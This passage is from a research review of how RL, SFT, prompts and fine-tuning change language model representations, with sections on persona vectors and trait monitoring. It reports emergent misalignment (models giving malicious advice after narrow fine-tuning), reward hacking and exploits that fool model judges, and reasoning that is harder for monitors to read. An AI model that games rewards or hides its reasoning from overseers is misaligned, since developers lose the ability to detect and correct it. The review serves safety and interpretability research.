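There is still some evidence that RL changes weights differently from SFT. Five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, visibly changed more of the same weights than chance would predict, with an overlap in one block of about 0.58, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance. Zhu and colleagues also found that RL mostly avoids the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, whereas SFT changes them. The share of unchanged weights does not measure this difference. It is also a poor guide to how much representations change, because changing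 a fifth of the weights in every layer can alter every activation.

A more informative test limits how much RL can change the model. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, each of which scales a fixed random pattern of changes to the weights of a 7B Qwen model. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with RL but only to 83% with SFT. With 120 numbers, accuracy reached 95% with RL and 84% with SFT.

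They explain this by how much information each training signal contains. If the model answers a problem four times and each answer is marked right or wrong, the rewards contain at most four bits. A written solution contains many more, but most of them describe its wording, and SFT doesn't separate these from the bits that matter. A very small update can store the few bits in the rewards but not the whole solution.

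The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, far too little to store much new mathematics, so the model must already have had nearly everything it needed for the improvement. Part of that improvement may again be format, since the paper also quotes a score of 88.2% that other researchers reported for the untrained model. With that baseline, the gain would be about 3 points instead of 15. *Tina* (2025) had already suggested that small RL updates mainly teach a model the form of a good answer.

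### Bypassing a capability without removing it

Preference training, which favours the better of two answers, often uses answers from other models, so it has features of both imitation and feedback. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee and colleagues used a preference method called DPO to make GPT-2 produce less toxic text, then looked at the parts of its MLP layers that promote toxic words. These parts had barely changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the residual stream so that it activated them less often. Strengthening the model's response to a few of these parts brought the toxic text back.

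In a representational profile, a bypassed component would have a strength close to zero on ordinary prompts, so a researcher could easily record it as absent. Researchers can tell whether it was bypassed or removed by testing whether a small intervention restores the behaviour. This case shows that bypassing can happen, but GPT-2 is a small, old model, so it doesn't show how often bypassing happens today.

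### Prediction and feedback in small models and people

*Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* trained two-layer transformers from scratch on an artificial language with different objectives, which would be expensive to do with large models. One model learned to predict the next word, another learned from labels whether a sentence was grammatical, and a third learned the same judgments by RL. In a yes-or-no task, a reward reveals the right answer just as a label does, so the last two models differ more in how they use the information than in how much they get.

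All three models learned their tasks well but represented the sentences differently. RSA correlations between the hidden layers of the prediction model and those of the label-trained model were about 0.08. Between runs of the same model with different seeds, they were 0.71 for prediction and about 0.77 for labels. The type of training therefore mattered far more than the seed, but the inputs also differed, because the prediction model saw only grammatical sentences while the label-trained model also needed ungrammatical ones.

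The researchers also scanned the brains of 102 adults on the first of seven days of learning the language. Although the adults judged sentences and received feedback, the prediction model matched their brain activity best. The RL model showed no significant match, even when averaged over ten seeds, which had a mean accuracy of 96%. Brain activity related to the label-trained model better predicted who would do well on new sentences on the seventh day. Adding this activity to early behaviour raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.27 to 0.43. This result is less certain than the first because the brain areas that matched the label-trained model varied greatly between seeds.

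In *The network architecture of value learning*, Mattar, Thompson-Schill and Bassett (2016) varied the feedback given to 20 adults, who learned the dollar values of 12 shapes over four days by choosing the more valuable of two. Half were told only whether they had chosen correctly, and the other half saw the value of the shape they had chosen. Both groups improved from chance to about 95% correct.

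The two groups' brain scans nevertheless differed at first. Mattar and colleagues measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. From these measurements, they could tell which of two people had received which feedback in 80% of cases on the first day and 69% on the fourth. On the first day, visual and motor areas were more strongly linked in people who saw the values, but this difference was no longer significant on the fourth. Each group had only eight people after exclusions, so the study could have missed a smaller lasting difference. It also had no group that copied given choices, and it measured links between regions rather than representations of the shapes. Still, it suggests that feedback can affect how learning begins more than how it ends, which is a reason to compare SFT and RL at several checkpoints.

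### Whether RL only elicits what the base model has

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. *Capsule Lens* cites Yue and colleagues, who argue that RL only makes a model favour solutions it could already produce, and Liu and colleagues, who found that prolonged RL expands the range of problems a model can solve.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Du and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a different model from the one they tracked, using 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model's attempts were right 23.5% of the time on average, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts each. It could therefore already solve these problems, and RL made it more likely to do so. The problems are fairly easy, however, so harder ones might give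 a different result.

*KARL* (2026) concludes that RL taught an agent that searches for information to solve problems its base model could not. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best of two attempts was better than the base model's best of 16. But RL can produce this pattern just by making the agent more likely to solve problems that the base model already solves occasionally. For example, if RL raises the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 50% per attempt, the agent has a 75% chance of solving it in two independent attempts, while the base model has about a 28% chance in 16.

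| Attempts | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 4% | 75% |
| 16 | 28% | over 99% |
| 64 | 73% | over 99% |
| 256 | 99% | over 99% |

The model did better with two attempts after RL than with 16 before it. The base model may already have been able to solve the problem, because 16 attempts are too few to rule that out.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's abilities if the chance of solving it stays above zero with unlimited attempts. Language models normally give every possible text some probability, however tiny, so by this definition a base model can already solve almost any problem that has a written solution. But a solution that the base model would find once in a billion attempts is new for all practical purposes, so asking whether reward training added an ability is meaningful only for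 a stated number of attempts.

This limit makes the two positions easier to reconcile. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) trained models on synthetic tasks and found that RL helped only at checkpoints where the model already reached some complete solutions. Knowing the individual steps was not enough. Once the researchers had taught the model to combine the steps, so that it sometimes succeeded, RL brought large gains. This is consistent with the GRPO loss, under which a group of answers that are all wrong has no effect on the weights. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL can help create abilities when something else, such as search, interaction with an environment or new information, makes previously unreachable solutions reachable.

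Elicitation is the better-supported explanation for ordinary RL on short maths problems, given the 29 problems, the effect of worked examples and the 13 trained numbers. The case for new abilities is stronger for long training and for agents that get information from their environment, but it needs tests with many more than 16 attempts.

None of this shows whether RL creates new features. A model could find a new solution by combining old features, or form a new feature that makes an old solution more reliable. Du and colleagues announce a synthetic test in which they know the features by construction, but they report no results from it. Such a test would need a feature that probes can't find in the base model, and a reward that the model can sometimes earn without that feature, so that RL has something to reinforce.

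## Changes within a context while the weights stay fixed

Imitation and reinforcement learning both change a model's weights, but a prompt can change its representations while the weights stay fixed. Attention draws on earlier tokens, so the word "apple" has a different activation after a page about computers than at the start of a text. Examples, instructions and a user's corrections all change representations through this mechanism.

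### Familiar words on an arbitrary grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "car", at random on a four-by-four grid. They produced a long list of words by stepping repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour, and fed the list to Llama 3.1 8B without mentioning a grid. They counted a prediction as correct if it was any neighbour of the last word.

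For each word, the researchers averaged the activations from its most recent occurrences. After enough text, the first two principal components of these averages in layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides in layer 26, matching their places on the ring.

To measure the match, they used the Dirichlet energy,

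E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²,

where hᵢ is the average activation of word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. Suppose a ring links A, B, C and D in that order, and their activations are the corners of a square with sides of length 2. If the corners run A, C, B, D, two of the four links are diagonals, and the energy is 8 + 4 + 8 + 4 = 24, counting each link once. If the activations rearrange to follow the ring, it falls to 16. The energy would also fall if all the activations simply became alike, so Park and colleagues repeated the measurement on standardised activations. The results were similar but noisier.

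The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. The amount of text this takes varies. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) reproduced the experiment with the same Llama model, which assigned about 90% of the probability to valid neighbours after roughly 1,000 tokens. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested three Gemma 3 models and one OLMo 2 model. On four-by-four grids, the activations matched the grid best after 100 to 850 tokens, depending on the model and prompt format. In some tests, the match later got worse.

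A new arrangement can also coexist with the old one. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order, the usual order remained in the first two principal components, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions still came to follow the new order, so the directions with the most variance were again a poor guide to behaviour.

### Whether the model uses the grid

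Arditi argues that the grid is a by-product of induction circuits. These circuits repeat word pairs from earlier in the text, which always gives a valid answer here because consecutive words in the list are neighbours. Averaged over many occurrences, the information that the circuits' previous-token heads pass on also mixes each word with its neighbours:

new eᵢ = eᵢ + average of eⱼ over the neighbours j of i.

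Arditi applied this step once to 16 random vectors, and their principal components formed a clear grid. This happens because the step makes the vectors of nearby words more similar. For example, in a long ring of words whose original vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the step raises the cosine from 0 to 0.67 between neighbours and to 0.17 between words two places apart, while all other pairs stay at 0.

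Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40 but left the grid intact, so the grid alone is not enough to produce good predictions. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to 0.30 and disrupted the grid, whereas removing 32 random heads reduced accuracy only to 0.85. Mixing doesn't fully explain the grid, because previous-token heads are active from the start of the text and the grid appears much later.

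Park and colleagues had tried to rule out copying. On a grid of n words, a given word has appeared at least once in l random draws with probability

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l,

which is 98% for 25 words and 100 draws. Llama's accuracy rose more slowly and in two phases. But this baseline assumes perfect copying after a single appearance, and a real circuit may need more repetitions.

They also changed the first two principal components of the last word's activation to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change. This shows that the two components affect the prediction, but they also help to identify the word, and a copying circuit that received another word's identity would predict that word's neighbours too.

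Two later studies argue that copying isn't the whole explanation. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 27B five-word walks on a larger grid. The model favoured valid neighbours about equally whether or not the same walk had appeared earlier. However, the researchers excluded only earlier runs of four or more words. The individual pairs could still have appeared, and an induction circuit needs only pairs.

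Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, computed the average difference between Llama's activations after grid walks and after ring walks. Adding five times this direction in ring contexts moved the predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. Random directions and directions from shuffled labels had almost no effect, which is good evidence that the model uses some general information about which graph it is on. The direction was much less effective at making the model predict specific neighbours that had not appeared together in the context, and the paper concludes that copying and a representation of the graph both contribute. The geometric evidence is weaker, because normalised energy, which is lower for a better match, rose slightly from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew.

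Lepori and colleagues tested whether models could use the grid for another task. After the walk, they gave examples of a rule, such as "go two steps down", and asked the model to apply it to another word. The best accuracy on four-by-four grids was about 40%. For a one-step rule, randomly picking a word that had appeared next to the given one would achieve 33%. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself wasn't the main obstacle. The words' activations also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. A representational profile would show the grid as present during the walk, but reliance on it as low for the second task.

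### An order stated as a rule

Instructions can have a stronger effect than examples. David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, told models that a shuffled order of the days of the week was the only valid one, then read the activation at the last token before the answer. In Gemma 4 31B, distances between the days' activations had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with distances in the new order and −0.03 with distances in the usual order. When the prompt described the days as a family tree instead, the activations were arranged by each day's level in the tree.

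This seems to contradict the weekday result of Park and colleagues, but they used lists of neighbouring pairs, an 8B model and activations at the day names themselves. David and Fomin found that in the larger model, activations at the day name still followed the usual order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. Llama 3.1 8B hardly formed the new order at all.

To test whether the models rely on these representations, David and Fomin replaced the activation of the day in the question with that of another day from the same prompt. The larger models then named the day that follows the replacement day, using the shuffled order when the prompt stated it and the usual order when it didn't. Gemma 31B did this every time, compared with 14% by chance. The model therefore combines the identity of a day with the order in the prompt. As David and Fomin acknowledge, this doesn't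 show that the circular arrangement itself carries the information. Gemma's direct answers were always right for one step but only 57% right across one to six steps, which would be surprising if it could read positions off a circle. When it worked through the steps in writing, it answered every question correctly.

### Factuality over a conversation

Conversations can also change how a model represents the truth of a statement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B. They took yes/no questions, attached each possible answer in turn, and recorded the activation at the answer token. With φ as the probe's score for "factual", they computed

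margin = Σ [φ(factual answer) − φ(false answer)]

over all questions. A question whose answers score 2 and −1 contributes 3, and if the scores swap, it contributes −3.

The first test used a short prompt that declared an "opposite day" and included two reversed answers. The margin for general questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, became negative. The probe might have been tracking which answer the model was expected to give, so the researchers trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts.

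They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not taken part in. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a model described the power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's answers changed in the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
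|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness percentages could come from as few as 22 questions, and some of the "factual" answers are open to dispute, such as whether a model has subjective experiences. The factual answers behind the chakra result are less disputable.

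Several controls narrow down the cause. When Gemma produced its own side of the consciousness conversation, the margin changed much as it did in the replay. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the margin switched back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories on similar themes changed the margin much less. After the chakra conversation, the researchers added a turn in which the user asked the model to review its answers and the model criticised them. The margin moved back towards the factual answers but did not become positive. The change was somewhat weaker in the 12B model and largely absent in the 4B one.

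Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. This fits the argument and the stories better than a lasting change of belief would. Statements about one topic had moved to the other side of the factuality direction, but the probe still worked on general facts, so the direction had not reversed for everything.

### Probes and directions fitted on short prompts

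A developer who fits a factuality probe on short prompts and checks it with general questions during a long conversation could therefore miss the probe's errors on the topic under discussion. Including opposite-day prompts in the training data didn't prevent this. The check has to use labelled statements about that topic at several points in the conversation. Retraining the probe on long conversations would show whether the information has only moved to another direction.

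An unsupervised method for finding truth directions was less reliable still. After long conversations, it often did worse than chance even on general questions.

Steering has the same problem. Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token before the answer. With no earlier conversation, steering along this direction made the model more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, it made "yes" less likely on the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, it had a similar effect with and without the conversation. A steering direction therefore needs testing at the point in a conversation where it will be used.

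Sparse autoencoders face a related difficulty, since researchers usually assume that a latent means the same thing throughout a text.

### Two models in two contexts

If someone tests a model on short prompts before training and in long conversations afterwards, the results mix the effects of training and context. Separating them takes four measurements: the model before and after training, each in a neutral and a loaded context. A loaded context is one that should affect the feature of interest. Here are invented activations of one feature:

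| | Neutral context | Loaded context | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After training | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Training raised the feature's baseline from 1 to 2. It also raised the effect of the context from 2 to 4, so it altered the model's response to context as well. The difference between the two context effects,

(6 − 2) − (3 − 1) = 2,

is called the interaction. Comparing only the first cell with the last would show a rise of 5, of which 1 is the change in baseline, 2 is the original effect of the context and 2 is the interaction.

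A simpler description of the same numbers is that training doubles the feature's strength in both contexts. If the whole activation doubled in length, the rescaling step in the next layer would largely cancel the change. The researcher should therefore also divide the feature's strength by the activation's length. If the interaction disappears after this division, the model's response to context may not have changed in any way that matters to later layers.

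The neutral context should be as long as the loaded one. Replaying conversations keeps the text identical for both models. Replayed and self-produced conversations gave similar results, which suggests that replaying loses little. The probe must work in all four cells, or a change in the reading could come from the probe. The interaction is noisier than any single measurement. If each cell has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the interaction's error has a standard deviation of 1, so an interaction of 2 would be only modest evidence. Using several versions of each context and several training seeds would reduce the error.

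David and Fomin provide a partial example. In the two loaded cells, where the prompt gave a shuffled order of months, the correlation between the model's arrangement of the months and the new order was 0.62 for the base version of Gemma 31B and 0.81 for the instruction-tuned version. In the neutral cells, where the prompt doesn't give the order, a random shuffle should on average correlate with neither model's arrangement, so tuning probably strengthened the response to the instruction. Measuring the neutral cells would confirm this.

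### Whether examples and fine-tuning have the same effect

Examples in a prompt can sometimes raise accuracy nearly as much as training does, as they did in a comparison with reinforcement learning on school maths problems, but the internal changes can still differ. *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compared prompt examples with supervised fine-tuning on the same question-answering task. Both produced a sharp transition in the middle of the network. In the layers before it, examples led the model to group questions by subject in a clear hierarchy. The clusters for different answers were more distinct in the fine-tuned model in the layers after the transition.

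In *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, Janapati and Ji (2024) estimated how many independent directions the representations vary in, and found consistently more with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Lee, Sabran and Saxe likewise report that learning from examples in the prompt preserves rich representations of the input. Behaviour can differ too. In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) found that models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights picked up implicit patterns much better from examples in the prompt than from fine-tuning on thousands of times as many examples.

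Learning from examples can also build a consistent internal structure that the model relies on. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B name objects from their descriptions. Accuracy rose from 75% with one example to 88% with 24. As the number of examples grew, the arrangement of the objects in the middle and late layers also became more alike across different sets of examples. Interventions showed that the model used this part of its activity to answer.

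A comparison between a base model with examples and a fine-tuned model without them changes both the prompt and the weights, so some of the difference may come just from the presence of extra text. The four-cell design allows a more direct test. For the same question, let h be the activation at the last token, and compute

c = h(base, examples) − h(base, unrelated text),

w = h(fine-tuned, unrelated text) − h(base, unrelated text).

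If examples and fine-tuning produce the same internal change, c and w should point in nearly the same direction, and examples should add little to the fine-tuned model. The fourth cell would test the second prediction.

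## Watching chosen traits during fine-tuning

Trait monitoring relies on the fact that prompts and fine-tuning can shift a model's activations in the same direction. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait such as flattery, find the direction in which its activations shift, and check whether fine-tuning also shifts them in that direction. They have to choose the trait in advance, so the method suits developers with a specific concern.

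### Building and testing a trait direction

Chen and colleagues introduced the procedure for chat models in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted it to base models. For each trait they wrote two opposing kinds of prompt, such as one that describes a cruel character and one that describes a harmless character. They combined 20 questions with five phrasings, and a second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. An instruction to be cruel doesn't guarantee a cruel answer, especially from an early checkpoint, so they kept only answers that passed on both scores. The persona vector at a given layer is

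v = (average activation over answers with the trait) − (average activation over answers without it).

To validate the vector, they steered with it on 20 other, neutral prompts:

h + c · μ · v/‖v‖,

where μ is the usual length of an activation at that layer. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. If the vector represents the trait, the answers should now show more of it, and random vectors should not have this effect.

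The next step is to project the model's activations onto the vector at each checkpoint. Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 5) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. Then v = (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). A model whose average activation on the test prompts is (2, 1) has a projection of 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.0.

| Checkpoint | Average activation | Projection | Shift | Trait score of answers |
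|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (2, 1) | 2.0 | – | 2 |
| Halfway through fine-tuning | (2.5, 1.5) | 2.7 | 0.7 | 3 |
| End of fine-tuning | (3, 2) | 3.4 | 1.4 | 25 |
| End of neutral training | (2.5, 1) | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2 |

Fine-tuning moved this model's projection by 1.4, or 28% of the distance between the two groups of answers, and neutral training accounts for 0.3 of the 1.4. Halfway through, the projection had moved but the behaviour had hardly changed. Developers hope for this kind of early warning, but they need several runs to distinguish it from noise.

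The projection also depends on the text used to measure the activations. If that text is each checkpoint's own answers, a cruel answer may raise the projection just because it contains cruel words, so the match between projection and behaviour is partly automatic. Measuring at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, avoids this.

### Persona vectors before and during fine-tuning

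Chen and colleagues studied traits such as malice, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and a tendency to hallucinate. Barez and colleagues report that shifts along the vectors for such traits correlated strongly with both intended and unintended personality changes after fine-tuning. But one general difference between good and bad training data could also produce a strong correlation. The result would be more convincing if the vector for sycophancy predicted sycophancy better than the vector for malice did.

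Projecting the training data onto a vector before training also flagged datasets and single examples that would induce the trait. Suppose a model's own answers to some prompts have an average projection of 2.0, and the dataset's answers to the same prompts, run through the same model, average 3.1. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write answers like those in the dataset, so its projection should rise. Both sets of answers must be to the same prompts because some prompts give a high projection whatever the answer.

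Chen and colleagues also steered the model along the vector, toward the unwanted trait, during fine-tuning, which limited how much of the trait the model acquired. If the steering already supplies the shift that would lower the loss, training is less likely to build that shift into the weights, and the developer can remove the steering afterwards. Strong steering can make a model incoherent, so a developer should also compare the model's ordinary abilities with those from an unsteered run.

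### A vector that steers well can measure badly

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The first usable vectors appeared within 0.22% of pretraining. The vector for evil reached its full steering effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour could barely be steered even at the end. The method only works once a model can write coherent text, so it may have missed earlier directions for these traits.

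Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. These earliest vectors would measure changes poorly, because a shift of 1.4 purely along the final direction would register as only about 0.42. Someone who extracts a vector once and uses it throughout a long training run could therefore miss most of a change.

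The researchers also compared the effects of steering after each stage of post-training. SFT clearly reduced the effect only for impoliteness. For evil and sycophancy, the effect fell at the next stage, preference training with DPO, and RL reduced it little further. They conclude that post-training only adjusts how strongly the model expresses personas formed in pretraining. The transfer of early vectors supports part of this, but post-training could still add other directions. In Apertus 8B, vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the chat version. These tests also measure how easily an added vector can change a model's behavior. Only projection would show whether post-training had shifted the model's ordinary activations.

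### Persona features in emergent misalignment

Persona vectors start from a named trait. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead started from a known change in behaviour and looked for the features behind it. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. The OpenAI researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

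To find the features, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran 44 test prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the latents by how much their average activation increased. Then they steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. Subtracting these ten from the misaligned models reduced the misbehaviour.

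The most effective latent, tenth in the ranking, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

The rise in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, even when measured on a single prompt. But the researchers had selected the latent partly because it grew in nine of these misaligned models, so some of this separation was a result of how they chose it.

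Their models trained on mixtures of good and bad answers provide a better test. The latent grew substantially when only 5% of the data was bad, whereas misaligned answers appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent therefore responds to a smaller share of bad data than the behavioural test does. But these were separate models rather than checkpoints of one run, so the result doesn't show that the latent gives a warning earlier in training.

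Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers also caused broad misbehaviour, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. Because a reward carries little information, Wang and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning drew on a representation the model already had.

The misaligned behaviour was mostly easy to reverse. The researchers took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and retrained it on either secure code or correct health advice, for 35 steps of four examples each. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. On a broader set of tests, some misbehaviour remained above its original level even after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so good advice in another field may suppress the broad persona but leave more of the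 narrow coding habit. These results cover only behaviour, so the toxic persona latent would need to be measured at each retraining step to show whether the internal change had reversed too.

### Forecasting reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Abahana and colleagues (2026), whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, studied it in RLHF, a form of RL in which the reward reflects human preferences. They sorted failures between successive checkpoints into four classes. In reward hacking, the reward rises while quality for human users falls. In collapse, both fall. The other two are proxy under-alignment and disagreement specific to one evaluator.

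Their model predicted later reward hacking with an AUC of 0.82, using inputs that included the reward model's uncertainty, the trained model's drift and the diversity of its outputs. As researchers normally use these terms, none of the three requires the trained model's hidden activations. Drift compares the trained model's output probabilities with those of the starting model, diversity is a property of its texts, and the uncertainty is that of the reward model, a separate network. The result is therefore no evidence that trait directions can forecast reward hacking. Researchers could test that by adding projections onto those directions to the inputs and checking whether the forecast improves.

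An AUC of 0.82 would also produce many false alarms when reward hacking is rare. If scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 20% of harmless transitions between checkpoints would catch about two-thirds of the harmful ones. If 10 of 100 transitions lead to reward hacking, the developer would get about 7 correct warnings and 18 false ones.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) forecasts, before RL begins, which exploits will take hold in runs where a language model judges the answers. It combines how often the model already produces an exploit with how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In one run, the model used one exploit in 2.13% of answers, and the judge accepted 61% of these. The figures for a second exploit were 0.59% and 90%. Multiplying each pair gives 1.3% and 0.5%, so the first exploit should earn more undeserved reward, and it was the one that took hold. Across 33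 runs with planted exploits, the combined measure predicted whether any would take hold with an AUC of 0.865, compared with 0.815 for the judge's error rate alone. This forecast uses only the outputs of the model and the judge, so an internal measure should improve on it before a developer relies on that measure.

### The assistant's persona and its emotions

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) measures a chat model's whole character instead of one trait. It computes a vector for the default assistant and one for each of many other roles, then subtracts the mean of the other roles' vectors from the assistant's. In several models, the resulting axis lined up with the first principal component of the role vectors. A model's projection onto this axis can shift within a single conversation, for instance when the user is in emotional distress.

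Researchers at Anthropic proposed the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) supports this for emotions. It found that probes detected emotional content equally well in base and instruction-tuned models, though tuning rearranged the geometry of the representations. *Story Imprinting* (2026) cites a finding that emotion vectors extracted from stories about people can predict and change the assistant's preferences.

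Emotion directions need careful definition, however. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) looked for arousal, the dimension from calm to excited, in base and tuned models. With a set of 45 emotions, arousal was the third principal component of the emotion representations in all six conditions, not the second, as researchers might expect. In resampled data, it was the second component only 25% to 36% of the time. Anyone who tracked "the second component" through fine-tuning could mistake this instability for an effect of training.

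Behavioural tests of a persona can also miss differences that matter later. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared ordinary pretraining with pretraining that included material about the desired persona from the first token. The two models were nearly indistinguishable on a test of the intended values throughout pretraining, but after the same post-training they scored 55.2% and 66.7% respectively. The base models must have differed internally, and projecting their activations onto directions for the intended values might have revealed the difference earlier.

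### How laboratories plan to use such measures

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI propose an early-warning system that combines sparse autoencoders with other methods, such as probes. Anthropic's interpretability team has stated a similar aim. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes the team's shift from a long-term effort to understand models fully to research that can help with safety within about 18 months. The team wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training and deployment and to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

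A model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to, which strengthens the case for reading its activations directly. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Neither finding shows that trait directions would detect what the written reasoning leaves out.

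A developer would set an acceptable range for a trait's projection, measure the projection at each checkpoint, and change the data or return to an earlier checkpoint when it leaves that range. Barez and colleagues found no published system that does all of this at scale. They also note that in nearly all the evidence for internal early warnings, researchers chose the signal after seeing how training turned out.

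### What a list of traits misses

A projection measures only movement along its own direction. If fine-tuning changed the example model's activation by (−4, 3), the projection would change by 0.6 · (−4) + 0.8 · 3 = 0, even though the change in activation is as large as the distance between answers with and without the trait.

Overlapping traits cause the opposite error. If the directions for two traits have a cosine similarity of 0.5, a shift of 1.4 along the first registers as 0.7 on the second. In Olmo 3, the vectors for evil and impoliteness evolved in parallel, so a rise in one may partly reflect a rise in the other.

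One name can also cover several behaviours, so a single score for "misalignment" would hide the differences between them. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted evil answers by motive and found that cruelty for pleasure became more common early in pretraining, while other motives stayed rare. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors.

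Some traits would not occur to anyone in advance. Wang and colleagues discovered that an internal OpenAI version of GPT-4o, trained to answer every request, recommended suicide to users unprompted. Finding such behaviour requires an open-ended search for differences, such as model diffing. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment test, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, but someone would have had to read the list and recognise that these four mattered.

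Dividing the squared shift along the named direction by the squared length of the whole change gives the share of the change that the trait accounts for, which can indicate whether such a search is worthwhile. In the table, fine-tuning changed the activation by (1, 1), so the share is 1.4²/2, or 98%. For the change of (−4, 3), it is zero. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a random direction would account for about 0.02% on average, so a share of 5% would be far above chance but would still leave 95% of the change unexplained. When several traits overlap, projecting the change onto the space that their directions span before calculating the share avoids counting the same movement twice.

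## Judging whether a description of change is right

A rise in a trait's projection during fine-tuning doesn't by itself show that training made the model rely on that trait, and neither does a new latent or a lower similarity score. Readers can judge such a claim only if they are told which result would count against it.

### From a claim to a prediction that can fail

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to label support tickets as urgent or not urgent, and an analyst claims that training made the model rely on politeness. This claim is vague enough to fit many different results. The politeness direction may have grown, a probe may detect politeness more accurately, or the model may label blunt tickets "urgent" more often. The analyst therefore makes four decisions before looking at any results.

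| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Intervention | at the last token in layer 16, give a blunt ticket the politeness value of a polite ticket about the same problem |
| Measure | the average fall in the log odds of "urgent" over 400 such pairs |
| Baseline | five copies of the starting model, trained for just as long on tickets in which politeness gives no clue to urgency |
| Threshold | the fall in five fine-tuned copies must exceed the baseline by at least 0.5 on average |

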